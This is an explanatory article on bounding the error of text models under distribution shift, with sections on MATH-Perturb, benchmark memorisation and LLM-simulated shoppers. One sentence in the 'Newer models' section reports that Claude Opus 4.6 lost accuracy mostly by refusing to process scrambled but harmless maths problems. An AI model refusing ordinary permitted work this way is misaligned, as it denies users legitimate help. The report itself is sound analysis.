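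If the company doesn't know ρ and C_Y, it can set both to their maximum of 1 and choose only C_D. With C_D at its true value of 0.8, the worst case is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 67%, well above the true error rate of 46% but still informative. C_D has no maximum, so the formula can give impossible error rates, such as 167% at C_D = 3. Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that a limit on the outcome can rule out some combinations of the parameters, in which case the bound is looser than necessary. They suggest capping the bound at that limit, here 100%. They also show how to add a margin for sampling error, since the short estimate, σ and ν all come from finite samples.

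A more detailed representation doesn't necessarily reduce σν. It tends to reduce σ, because the loss model has more information, but it also makes source and target texts easier to tell apart, which increases ν. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, which uses a similar bound for a different purpose, found this in Reddit posts about weight-loss drugs. One detailed text representation had a far larger ν² than any other, and compressing it to 200 numbers reduced ν² while leaving σ² about the same. However, if a more detailed representation captures some of the missing information, C_D falls as ν rises. A developer who compares two representations while assuming the same C_D for both will miss this and may pick the less detailed one.

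### Choosing values for the unknown factors

ρ, C_Y and C_D are sensitivity parameters. The data can't determine them, so the bound is only as good as the values the developer assumes. One way to make the choice less arbitrary is benchmarking, which measures how strong a known variable is and uses that as a guide to the unknown one.

The company could use topic as a benchmark by pretending not to know which complaints are about billing and calculating how much explanatory power it loses. In the first example, topic explains 12% of the variation in mistakes, so C_Y = 0.35. Adding topic increases the average squared density ratio from 1 to 1.36, so C_D = 0.6. The correlation is 1, and multiplying it by C_Y and C_D gives 0.21. For the model that includes topic, σν is 0.47. A hidden variable as strong as topic could therefore add 0.21 × 0.47, or about 10 percentage points, to the estimate of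 34%.

The benchmark gives a safe bound only if the hidden variable is no stronger than topic. In the second example, the hidden variable was whether a customer had complained before, and the product was 0.35, so topic would have been too weak a benchmark.

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the approach to 401(k)s, the tax-favoured retirement plans that some American employers offer. People who are eligible for one have about $9,000 more in savings than otherwise similar people. The data include income, age and education but little about the employer. An omitted employer characteristic as strong as income could explain the whole difference, but one a quarter as strong could not. They consider the first case implausible, because it is hard to think of anything about a firm that affects job choice more than pay does.

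They also work out a scenario based on the fact that many firms match part of what workers pay into the plan. If differences in matching explained 4% of the remaining variation in savings and 3% of that in eligibility, the effect could be overstated by up to $4,196. The effect would still be at least $4,808, or $2,497 after allowing for sampling error. These figures assume |ρ| = 1, though none of the recorded variables had a |ρ| above 0.5.

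Such arguments are harder to make about text, because no column in a representation is as easy to interpret as income. Lin and colleagues suggest two substitutes. A developer can remove features from the representation and measure the loss, as the company did with topic, or treat a richer representation as the long version and compare it with the one in use. But comparing two representations of the same text shows only what the simpler one missed. If the important variable is outside the text, like a customer's history, a developer may learn very little about its strength from this comparison.

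The result also depends on what the developer removes. For the weight-loss posts, *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* found that removing one category of words at a time, such as exercise or healing, reduced explanatory power only a little. Masking drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts themselves reduced it much more. A developer who benchmarks only against single word categories could badly underestimate how much the missing variable matters.

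Some evidence suggests that visible shifts are a reasonable guide to hidden ones. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) analysed 680 studies across 65 sites. Adjusting for the observed differences between sites wasn't enough to make the results agree, but the remaining shift was often no larger than the observed one. This supports using observed variables as benchmarks, at least in settings that resemble repeated runs of the same study. The finding is less reassuring when people respond to the model, as spammers do when they learn which words trigger a filter.

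A developer can also avoid choosing values by asking how strong the omitted variables would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the company will use the classifier if its error rate in the second country is below 40%. The short estimate is 30% and σν is 0.46, so the error rate stays below 40% as long as ρC_YC_D is below 0.10/0.46 = 0.22. The company still has to judge whether the product could plausibly reach 0.22 (its true value here is 0.35), but that is easier than naming the exact strength of variables nobody has measured.

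If the company later labels some target complaints, it can work backwards from the observed error rate. A rate of 46% implies a product of 0.16/0.46 = 0.35. This calculation attributes the entire gap to omitted variables, so any other problem, such as a badly fitted loss model, would make them look stronger than they are.

### Training for the worst case

Lin and colleagues also use the bound for training. They treat the assumed strengths as limits that define a set of plausible target distributions. They then choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss over that set, rather than minimising the average loss on the source or the doubly robust estimate of the loss on the target.

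In its general form this is awkward to calculate. The loss depends on the model, so every time training changes the model, g has to predict something new. For a large family of tasks, Lin and colleagues found a way around this. The loss in these tasks has the form

ℓ = b(η) − Y·η

where η is the model's raw score for the text, and terms that don't affect training are left out. For regression, η is the prediction and b(η) = η²/2. For yes-or-no classification, η is the logarithm of the predicted odds and b(η) = log(1 + e^η). Text generation fits too, because a language model makes a classification at each step when it chooses the next token, and the losses add up.

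The term b(η) doesn't involve the label, so a developer can calculate it directly on the target texts. Only Y·η needs labels. The model g can therefore predict the label Y itself, which doesn't change during training, and η moves into the weights, so that α = η·Q/P. The doubly robust estimate becomes

L_DR = E_Q[b(η) − η·g] − E_P[α·(Y − g)]

The stability assumption is also weaker, since only the average label for a given X and Z has to be the same in both distributions.

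The bound has the same form as before, but σ now measures errors in predicting the label, and ν² is the average of the squared new weights. (The published formula for ν² omits the square.) Since the weights contain η, the worst case gets worse as the model's scores move away from zero. Training for the worst case therefore makes the model's predictions more cautious.

The marketplace example from the first section shows the effect. The best slope for predicting sales from a description's enthusiasm, x, was 3.5 on the first marketplace and 0.5 on the second. Suppose that x² averages 1 and that descriptions are equally enthusiastic on both marketplaces. Let K be the assumed value of ρC_YC_Dσ. For a model that predicts wx, the worst-case loss is

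w²/2 − 3.5w + K·|w|

This is smallest at w = 3.5 − K. With K = 0, the result is the ordinary slope of 3.5. With K = 3, it is 0.5, the correct slope for the second marketplace. At K = 3.5 or more, the slope is zero and the model's prediction does not depend on the description.

A good choice of K can thus help a great deal, but too large a K discards useful information. The method can also only reduce the slope. If the shift had been favourable, with enthusiastic descriptions even more closely tied to good products on the second marketplace, the right slope would have been above 3.5, and worst-case training would have moved the model in the wrong direction.

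### What the bound does not cover

The bound assumes that the expected loss for a given text and given outside variables doesn't change. Suppose the second country's managers have a different idea of what counts as urgent, and the classifier gets 60% of returning customers' complaints wrong there instead of 50%. The true error rate is then 55%, but the bound would be 46% even with exactly the right sensitivity parameters for customer history.

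Counting the managers' definition of urgency as another outside variable would not save the bound. The expected loss would then be stable given all the variables, but the second country's definition never occurs in the source, so the density ratio would be infinite, which breaks the other assumption. Complaints about a product that didn't exist when the company collected its training data break it in the same way. Reweighting cannot show how the classifier handles complaints that have no counterpart in the source.

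A developer can sometimes detect this problem in the texts. A very large ν or a negative estimate of ν² is a warning sign. Because ν² is the average of a square, it can't be negative, but the usual estimate, 2E_Q[α] − E_P[α²], can be if the estimated ratios are poor. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* warns that a negative value may indicate a severe lack of overlap, though small ones can be due to noise. The outside variables are harder to check. If a kind of customer exists only in the target and writes like everyone else, the developer can't detect this from the data.

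*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) offers an alternative that doesn't require describing the hidden variable. The method was developed for applying trial results to a wider population. It assumes that, for any given input, no outcome becomes more than Λ times as common or as rare. If the classifier gets 30% of complaints wrong and Λ is 1.5, the error rate can rise to 45% at most. A Λ of 1.54 would cover the true rate of 46%. The reason outcomes change doesn't matter, so the method also covers a new definition of urgency.

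However, the limit has to hold for every input, while C_Y and C_D describe averages. Chernozhukov and colleagues object to similar worst-case limits on how much a hidden variable can affect who receives a treatment. In their example, the hidden variable has almost no influence on average, but no finite limit holds for everyone. *Sharp Bounds* argues for the stricter limit, because an average can hide very large changes in a few cases, and ruling these out gives a narrower range. For complaints, a limit on every text seems hard to defend. If the company recalls one model of heater, complaints about its smell may go from almost never urgent to always urgent, even if nothing else changes.

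## Testing the bound on mathematics problems, reviews and hate speech

Lin and colleagues tested their bound in four experiments. In one, they evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems. In the other three, they trained small models to predict how helpful a review is, how positive a sentence sounds and whether a comment is hate speech. They had the correct answers for every target set, so they could compare the bound with the models' actual performance.

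The source in the mathematics experiment is MATH, a public collection of problems from American high school competitions. The targets are two sets of altered MATH problems. Huang, Guo and colleagues created them in *MATH-Perturb* (2025) to test whether models that do well on MATH can reason about new problems or have memorised how to solve the old ones.

### How MATH-Perturb alters a problem

Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest MATH problems, and twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each. In MATH-P-Simple, the original method still works, and usually only the numbers change. In MATH-P-Hard, a small edit makes the original method fail. Both kinds of edit change the answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating the original answer.

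In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three are sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter has to be sitting next to both of the others. When the three are in a row, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the order, solved the original problem and answered 1/12.

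The edits are so small that it is hard to tell from the text which kind of change a problem has had. Huang and colleagues used a standard text representation to find the original of each altered problem. The simple versions scored 0.995 and the hard ones 0.986, where 1 means that the right original always came first.

The difference in accuracy is much larger. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by six of the eighteen models tested, which did not include GPT-4.1.

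| Model | Original | MATH-P-Simple | MATH-P-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

### Memorisation or difficulty

All eighteen models did worse on MATH-P-Hard than on the originals, by 5 to 32 points. This doesn't show that they had memorised MATH, because the modified problems are also harder, even for a student who had never seen the originals. For example, the annotators raised the degree of polynomials or made numbers too large to try every case.

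MATH-P-Simple is a better test than MATH-P-Hard of whether models remember answers, because its problems are about as difficult as the originals. GPT-4o lost 5 points on it, compared with 28 on MATH-P-Hard, so remembered answers can explain only a small part of the larger drop. The 5-point drop does look like memorisation, because almost all of it came from problems in MATH's training set. GPT-4o solved 13 fewer of those 164 problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 68.9% to 61.0%, but it solved only one fewer of the 115 problems from the test set. MetaMath, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, shows the clearest signs of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from the training set but only 5% of those from the test set, and its accuracy on the training problems fell to 7% when their numbers were changed.

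A model can also memorise a method and apply it where it no longer works, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the round table. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to this kind of memorisation. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough, but on these figures most of the errors had other causes.

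In another experiment, the researchers put the original problem and its solution into the prompt. This comes close to an intervention, because they decide what the model has seen. On MATH-P-Hard, the example fixed 24% to 40% of the large models' errors. It also made them fail many problems they had solved without it, and for most models the net gain was under 5 points. Familiarity with the original can therefore mislead a model even when it can solve the new problem.

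In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered problems by swapping the answer with one of the given numbers. If a problem asks how many pens there are in 4 boxes of 6, the reversed version gives the total of 24 and asks for the number of boxes. On a set of 500 MATH problems, 12 of the 20 open-weight models they tested did better on the reversed versions, 7 did worse and one scored the same. If the scores had depended mainly on remembered answers, most should have fallen, unless the reversed problems were also easier. But even when a model's average scores on the two versions were similar, the problems it solved changed a good deal, and some models gave the original answer to the reversed question. Models from the same family also tended to fail on the same problems, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

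### The standard estimate was too optimistic

Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve the problems in all three sets. They then estimated its performance on the altered problems as a developer without the answers would have to, using a loss model fitted on MATH and a density ratio. Both need a representation of the problems, and they tried six. Two came from the lexicons LIWC and Empath, which count the words in a text that belong to categories such as emotion or family. Three came from the older language models BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM, and the sixth came from GPT-4.1 itself. Because GPT-4.1 solved the problems in every case, the comparison shows only how much each representation leaves out when used to predict GPT-4.1's performance.

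The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic on both altered sets, and the gap was larger on MATH-P-Hard. A developer who had corrected for every visible difference between MATH and MATH-P-Hard would still have expected GPT-4.1 to do better than it did. This makes sense because the hard versions look so similar to the originals. If a representation doesn't separate the two sets, the estimate stays close to GPT-4.1's score on MATH, just as the estimate for the second country's complaints stayed at the first country's error rate.

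They then raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables, ρC_YC_D, until the worst case equalled the true performance. This happened on both sets, but some strength will always close the gap when the estimate is too optimistic and σν is above zero, so the match itself is no evidence that the bound is useful. For example, if the estimated error rate is 20% and σν is 0.4, the worst case is 20% plus 40 points times the assumed strength. It equals a true error rate of 35% at a strength of 0.375, and a true error rate of 80% at a strength of 1.5.

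A more informative test would fix the strength in advance by benchmarking, then check whether the worst case is close to the true performance. Lin and colleagues say that the bound will give a more accurate picture if the chosen values are plausible, but they don't discuss a benchmarked value for these problems. Benchmarking could also mislead a developer who measured the strength on MATH-P-Simple and used it for MATH-P-Hard. In their results, the inferred strength was much larger on MATH-P-Hard, so the worst case would still have been too optimistic.

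### Why GPT-4.1 had the smallest inferred strength

On MATH-P-Simple, all the representations led to similar strengths. On MATH-P-Hard they differed, and GPT-4.1 had the narrowest range and the lowest upper limit. Lin and colleagues trace this to GPT-4.1's value of ν², the overlap measure. Because density ratios average 1, ν² can't be lower than 1, and it equals 1 only when the source and target are indistinguishable in a representation. Most of the other representations had values close to 1, while GPT-4.1's was much larger. They conclude that GPT-4.1 captured a difference in logic that the others did not, and present the comparison as a way to test whether a model has learned a concept.

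The way the strength is calculated makes this conclusion less secure. The inferred strength is the gap between true and estimated performance, divided by σν. With a gap of 10 points and σ = 0.4, the strength is 0.25 if ν is 1 and 0.125 if ν is 2. A representation that separates the two sets more sharply therefore gets a lower strength even if its estimate is just as wrong. The separation helps only if it is based on something related to GPT-4.1's mistakes, and a smaller gap would be more direct evidence of that.

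GPT-4.1 might also have told the sets apart by recognising the MATH problems as familiar, without noticing anything about their logic. Lin and colleagues chose these data because they expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH in training but not MATH-Perturb. Familiarity should also separate MATH from MATH-P-Simple, and GPT-4.1 didn't stand out there, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the gap on MATH-P-Simple was small, so the inferred strengths would be small and close together whatever the value of ν.

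The overlap estimate for Empath is wrong, because ν² came out as a large negative number and its true value can't be negative. Lin and colleagues read this as a possible sign that source and target hardly overlap, and they cite Empath's very wide range of strengths as evidence of a large bias. But the formula uses ν, which isn't a real number when ν² is negative, so Empath's range doesn't mean much. LIWC also counts words in categories, and its estimate showed almost perfect overlap on the same problems, so a failure in estimating the density ratio seems more likely than a real lack of overlap.

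### Memorisation as the omitted variable

Memorisation can be treated as an omitted variable, although it looks like a rival explanation. Whether a model saw a problem in training affects its chance of solving it, is not stated in the problem, and differs between MATH and MATH-Perturb. This treatment is difficult because the model may have seen every MATH problem and no MATH-Perturb problem.

Suppose a model has seen 80% of the source problems and none of the target problems. It gets 5% of the seen problems wrong and 25% of the unseen ones, so its error rate is 9% on the source and 25% on the target. If the representation doesn't show which problems the model has seen, the standard estimate for the target is 9%. The true density ratio is 0 for seen problems and 1/0.2 = 5 for unseen ones, so C_D is 2. If the model has seen 99% of the source, the ratio for unseen problems is 100 and C_D is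 about 10.

If the model has seen *all* of the source, the ratio is infinite and the bound's overlap assumption fails. The source then contains no information about how the model does on problems it hasn't seen. A researcher could still calculate a strength from the scores, such as about 0.9 for error rates of 5% on the source and 25% on the target, but this number would no longer measure C_Y and C_D. Since MATH is public and old, GPT-4.1 may have seen nearly all of it.

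The method that a problem requires could also be the omitted variable. A mathematician could identify it from the text, but word counts don't capture it. The experiment can't separate this explanation from memorisation, because the MATH-P-Hard problems are both new to the model and different in logic. New problems that resemble MATH in difficulty and method would help, and MATH-P-Simple comes fairly close. The small gap on MATH-P-Simple suggests that novelty alone was not the main cause of GPT-4.1's larger gap on MATH-P-Hard.

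### Newer models

GPT-4.1 is a model from April 2025, and its performance is a poor guide to what models can do now. *MathNet* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4% on 6,400 olympiad problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3%. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running its set of MATH problems on new models because the scores no longer distinguish them (*MATH 500*, 2026). The top three models all scored at least 96% by January 2026.

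The strongest models have since solved research problems in mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that has experts grade AI solutions to research problems, gave five systems ten such problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them at a cost of $36, and a more expensive system built on the same model solved nine. That month, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that an internal model had produced a broad range of new results on open problems, which it can't have memorised because nobody had solved those problems.

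Nobody seems to have published MATH-Perturb scores for the strongest models of 2026. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They scrambled problems from the AIME, a harder American competition, in 13 ways, such as writing words backwards or mixing two problems together word by word, and nearly always told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 53% and 47% for two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because the model refused to process the scrambled text.

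These scores suggest that changes of form now cause the best models little trouble, with some exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. Scrambling the text this way leaves the mathematics unchanged, so it resembles MATH-P-Simple more than MATH-P-Hard. The bound would not help predict such failures, because scrambled text differs from ordinary text in any representation, but an ordinary set of problems contains nothing like it for a model to learn from.

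### Training on reviews with hidden features

The other three experiments test the bound as a training objective. Lin and colleagues trained each model for the worst case and compared it with two others, one trained on the standard doubly robust estimate and one trained with no adjustment for the shift. All are linear models with word-category features, so they are much more like the marketplace regression at the start than like GPT-4.1.

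The review experiment uses Amazon reviews of musical instruments as the source and reviews of office products as the target. Lin and colleagues picked the ten LIWC categories that best predicted the number of helpfulness votes from customers. They generated an artificial score from these categories and used it as the prediction target instead of the votes. In each of 100 runs, they hid a random selection of the ten categories from the model. Because they had created the score, they could calculate the true sensitivity parameters for each run and use them in training.

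Training for the worst case gave better results than the doubly robust estimate, and the difference grew as the hidden features became stronger. This shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold and the developer knows the right parameters. The artificial score depends on the ten features in the same way for both kinds of product, so the stability assumption holds by design. With real votes, that relationship might differ between guitars and staplers, and nobody could calculate the parameters.

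The comparison also leaves out a simple alternative, which is to penalize large coefficients, as in ridge regression. Statisticians have long used such penalties to make predictions more cautious, and this often helps on new data without any theory of omitted variables. Worst-case training also adds a penalty, one that grows with the size of the model's predictions, and Lin and colleagues don't describe a penalty of this sort in either baseline. Some of the gain might therefore come from caution in general. The bound adds a way to choose how much caution to apply, but only if the developer has a good idea of the parameters.

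### Sentences with a hidden intent

EmoBank is a collection of sentences that annotators rated from 1 to 5 for how positive they sound. Each sentence also has a rating for how positive the writer meant to be. Lin and colleagues used sentences with a high intent rating as the source and those with a low rating as the target. The model had to use LIWC features, without the intent rating, to predict how positive a sentence sounded to the annotators.

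Nobody knows the true sensitivity parameters, so the researchers tried eleven values of ρC_YC_D, where zero gives the standard doubly robust model. Performance on the target improved as the value rose, peaked at around 0.8 and then declined. The researchers infer that the omitted variables are strong and identify the writer's intent as one of them, which the data don't directly show.

The writer's intent may not be missing from the text, however. An annotator who reads only the sentence can respond to that intent only as far as the words convey it. Word categories then miss information that is in the wording, for example if they count "not bad at all" as negative. A better representation might fix this without any worst-case training.

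The overlap assumption is doubtful too. The source contains only sentences rated high for intent, and the target contains only sentences rated low. If intent is the omitted variable, its target values never occur in the source, so the density ratio is infinite. The improvement is real, but the theory behind the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The improvement may have a simpler explanation. The penalty pulls predictions towards zero. If the ratings entered the model on their original scale of 1 to 5, this would lower every prediction, which could help because the target was chosen to have less positive sentences. Suppose the ratings average 3.4 in the source and 2.6 in the target, and the features are so poor that the model gives every sentence the same rating. With no penalty, it predicts 3.4, which is 0.8 too high for the target. A penalty of the right size lowers the prediction to 2.6, and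 a larger one lowers it too far. As the penalty grew, performance would rise and then fall, as it did in the experiment.

If source and target were swapped, the right answer would be 3.4, and the same penalty would lower the prediction from 2.6 to 1.8, doubling the error. Running the experiment in both directions would show how much of the gain depends on which dataset is the source. If Lin and colleagues centred the ratings around zero before training, this explanation doesn't apply.

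### Hate speech on Reddit and Gab

The last experiment uses real comments that annotators labelled as hate speech or not. The source is Reddit and the target is Gab, another social media site. The omitted variables here are more plausibly outside the text, since the same traits may affect both which site people choose and what they post there. The features come from SenteCon, which scores word categories but takes context into account.

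Performance on Gab peaked when ρC_YC_D was only about 0.06, and more pessimistic training eventually lowered it. Lin and colleagues conclude that omitted variables matter much less here than in EmoBank. They suggest that the text already shows most of the difference between the sites, or that the sites differed little to begin with, because the Reddit comments came from forums whose users were expected to resemble Gab's.

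The location of the peak does not reliably indicate how strong the omitted variables are. It shows how much caution helped, and caution doesn't help if the hidden shift is favourable, as in the marketplace example. A low peak for hate speech could mean that the omitted variables are weak, or that they are strong but did not shift in a harmful direction.

A developer without labels from the target can't look for the peak and has to pick one value. The two peaks differ by a factor of about 13, so a value that suits one task could be far too pessimistic for another. Lin and colleagues calculated benchmarks for both tasks by treating a richer representation from the language model MPNet as the long version. They show the benchmarks as a line on their plots and used them to set the range of values they tried. But they don't discuss how close the benchmarks came to the peaks, which is the comparison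 a developer would most need. It would also help to know whether training on the MPNet representation would have worked better than either linear model.

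## Simulated shoppers and what the prompt leaves out

A shop that wants to know how many customers it would lose by raising a price can run an experiment or a survey. Many firms now sell a cheaper alternative, in which a language model answers in place of the customers. Here the omitted variables are details missing from the prompt, which its writer could in principle supply. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that a model fills the gaps with guesses that depend on the price, and that supplying the missing details can make the results worse.

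### A demand curve that rises before it falls

Gui and Toubia picked 40 supermarket products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, and looked up their regular prices at Walmart. They tested 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. In each prompt, they told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer in a grocery store, named one product and one price, and asked whether it would buy. They ran each of the 440 combinations of product and price 50 times. They also surveyed about 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, who answered much the same question for all 40 products at randomly drawn prices.

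People bought less as prices rose. GPT-4o-mini's purchases first increased with the price and then decreased, so its demand curve was an inverted U. The curve kept this shape even when the researchers left out a price of zero, which is rare in ordinary text.

To find out what the model was assuming, the researchers gave it prompts with blanks to fill in, such as the price the customer had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price, higher prices for competing products, and a later expiry date for the product itself. The price in a survey question can't change what a real respondent paid last month, although the respondent may wonder why a product is so cheap.

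A model's guesses about what the prompt leaves out can distort a simulated demand curve. Suppose that half of all customers buy a carton of juice when it costs the same as its rival, and that each dollar of difference changes this share by 10 points. If the rival costs $5, raising the price of the juice from $4 to $6 cuts the share from 60% to 40%. But if the model assumes that the rival costs $4.20 when the juice costs $4, and $5.80 when the juice costs $6, the share falls only from 52% to 48%. If the model also takes the $4 price as a sign that the carton is close to its expiry date, and this lowers the share at that price by 10 points, then raising the price to $6 increases the share from 42% to 48%.

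The filled-in blanks don't prove that these particular guesses drive the purchases. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) provide some more direct evidence in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*. They repeated the experiment and read GPT-4o's written reasoning. The model tended to treat a price of zero as a pricing error and therefore declined to buy.

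### Why a better model would not solve this

In ordinary text, prices are correlated with other circumstances. A shop that charges more for juice often charges more for everything, and juice close to its expiry date is often cheaper. A model trained on such text learns how people respond to prices that shops chose. The researchers wanted to know how people respond to a price set at random, but their prompt didn't say that the price was random. In the notation of the first section, the model weights the possible circumstances u by p(u | x), but simulating the experiment requires weighting them by p(u).

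Gui and Toubia imagine a model with unlimited, accurate purchase records, which answers every prompt by looking up the matching cases. In some records, the shop set the price of Coca-Cola from a forecast of demand. In others, it randomised that price alone, or the prices of all its soft drinks. A prompt that gives only the price of Coca-Cola matches all three kinds of record, and adding more records won't show the model which kind the researcher had in mind.

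They turn this into a short proof. Let s be the rule by which a researcher turns a question into a prompt, and f the model. The rule is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers, a₁ and a₂, become the same prompt:

s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p, with a₁ ≠ a₂

Suppose two questions, q₁ and q₂, have different answers but are turned into the same prompt p. The model has only one response to p, so f(s(q₁)) = f(s(q₂)) = f(p). If f(p) = a₁, the correct answer to q₁, then the model's answer to q₂ is wrong. For example, q₁ might be how many customers buy juice in shops that charge $6, and q₂ how many would buy it if an average shop raised its price to $6. Both can become the prompt "The juice costs $6. Would you buy it?"

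The proof nearly restates the definition, and it applies equally to a human expert. It shows that the model must get one of the questions wrong, but not which one. A model that assumed every price was set at random would be right about experiments and wrong about ordinary sales. The evidence that models tend to make the opposite error comes from the experiments, not the proof.

### Describing the customer and the rival product

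The obvious remedy is to put the omitted variables into the prompt. Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o-mini invent 500 customers for each product, with details such as age, income, occupation and household size, and then asked each customer about each price. The average demand curve moved closer to the human one but still didn't match it.

For the Coca-Cola, they also stated that a similar product cost $8.26, the Coca-Cola's own regular price. The demand curve became a step, with all the simulated customers buying the Coca-Cola when it cost no more than its rival and none buying it when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice what the rival costs. A researcher who studies people can record that price and adjust for it afterwards without drawing their attention to it, but the only way to fix a variable in a prompt is to mention it.

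Adding other details to the prompt can also make the results worse. When Gui and Toubia prompted a 2023 version of GPT-4 to simulate a customer who cared more about quality than price, the demand curve sloped upwards. They argue that adding an instruction to hold everything else constant doesn't help either, because a simulated customer who sees only one price has nothing to hold constant.

### Testing whether the simulated person has changed

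The same problem arises outside pricing. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two automated health coaches. If the first coach uses technical language and the second speaks in general terms, the model may play a serious athlete with the first and someone less active with the second. If the second coach gets better ratings, it may only be because the less active man is easier to please.

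One proposed test needs no human data. After the treatment, the researcher asks the simulated person about something the treatment can't have changed, such as race, and compares the answers between the two conditions. The difference is measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in the share giving each answer. If 40% say yes in one condition and 60% in the other, and the rest say no, the measure is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Sampling noise alone keeps it slightly above zero.

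In one experiment, simulated users discussed a film with an assistant instructed to either praise or criticise it. For most of the models, the users' reported race, citizenship and politics differed between the two conditions. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the oldest and smallest models, showed very little difference. Lin, Yun and colleagues suggest that models that are better at working out unstated context drift more. That can't be the full explanation, because Gemma-3-4B drifted the most in their other setting, an opinion survey that put a leading statement before each question.

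To reduce the drift, the researchers asked the simulated users in both conditions for further details, picked one of the answers at random and added it to both descriptions. In the survey, adding generic details such as region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models. Adding religion, and then answers to questions closely related to the topic, reduced it. The estimated treatment effect changed over the first few rounds and then levelled off.

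A stable estimate can still be wrong, and the study doesn't compare its effects with those in real people. Preventing drift doesn't guarantee realism either. Gui and Toubia fixed the rival's price at $8.26, but the demand curve was implausible.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer a different remedy, revealing the experimental design to the model. They call this unblinding because researchers usually hide the design from human participants. In theory, it directs the model to cases in which price was random and therefore unrelated to anything else.

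The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last row, the fine-tuning data also includes 10,000 observations from Amazon, where prices were not randomised.

| Fine-tuning | Blinded prompt | Informed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Experimental data, best result | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Experimental data plus Amazon data | 0.233 | 0.120 |

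Without fine-tuning, neither prompt works well. Predicting a purchase rate of 50% for every product and price would give an error of at most 0.5, which is better than the blinded simulation. Fine-tuning reduces the error far more than the informed prompt does, but it requires the kind of human answers the simulation was supposed to replace. The informed prompt can help even a model fine-tuned only on blinded prompts. One such model had an error of 0.126, slightly below the best blinded result.

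The informed prompt has its clearest advantage in the last row, where the Amazon data nearly doubled the error with blinded prompts but hardly affected it with informed ones. However, the Amazon examples always used a customer prompt, so in the blinded version they looked much like the experimental examples, and the model had little basis for telling them apart. In the informed version, only the experimental examples had the new prompt. This result fits the theory that different questions need different prompts, but a meaningless label on the experimental examples might have worked as well. Testing such a label would show whether the description of the experiment matters.

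### The role of the forecaster

The informed prompt changes more than the model's knowledge of the design. The blinded prompt has the model play a customer, while the informed one has it play "an AI expert in consumer behavior" who predicts the results of a survey. In the version of the informed prompt that asks for average results, the model also sees all the prices together and gives a purchase rate for each, such as 35%, instead of seeing one price and answering yes or no. As an expert, the model can draw on what economists have written about price sensitivity. Either that knowledge or the ability to answer with a rate might reduce the error without changing what the model assumes about rival products.

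No test in the November 2025 version, including its appendix, separates the effect of the new role from the effect of telling the model that the price is random. The earlier experiments with GPT-4 help a little, because the model remained a customer in them. It was also told that the shop was running an experiment and had drawn the price of the Coca-Cola at random between $1.96 and $7.86. Across 40 products, this kind of prompt produced a steeper demand curve. A 1% price rise cut demand by about 1.38%, close to estimates from real shops. The rival's price also depended much less on the product's own price, though some link remained.

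Kong and colleagues also kept the customer's role. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and none reproduced the human pattern with the uninformed prompt. They then added an introduction explaining that each participant sees a product at one of 11 prices between 0% and 200% of its regular value. All five demand curves now sloped downwards. GPT-4o's purchase rate fell from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to around 40% at the highest, and in its reasoning the model treated a price of zero as a genuine giveaway. Information about the design can therefore restore the slope without a change of role. It remains unclear how much of the drop from 0.532 to 0.397 is due to the role, because Kong and colleagues examined the shape of the curve and not the size of the error.

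Explaining the design in the prompt isn't always enough. In a crowdfunding game where investors have to judge an invention's quality from the inventor's offer, GPT-4o reproduced the human result only when the prompt also included instructions to apply Bayes' rule and compare expected values. A researcher who already knows which reasoning leads to the human result has less need for a simulation.

### What the model can guess from the design

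Researchers hide the design from people partly because participants who know what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. A model told that only the price varies can easily predict that purchases should fall as the price rises, since economics textbooks teach this. A downward-sloping demand curve is therefore weak evidence that the simulation captures how people shop. A harder test would use treatments that had no effect or whose effects surprised the researchers.

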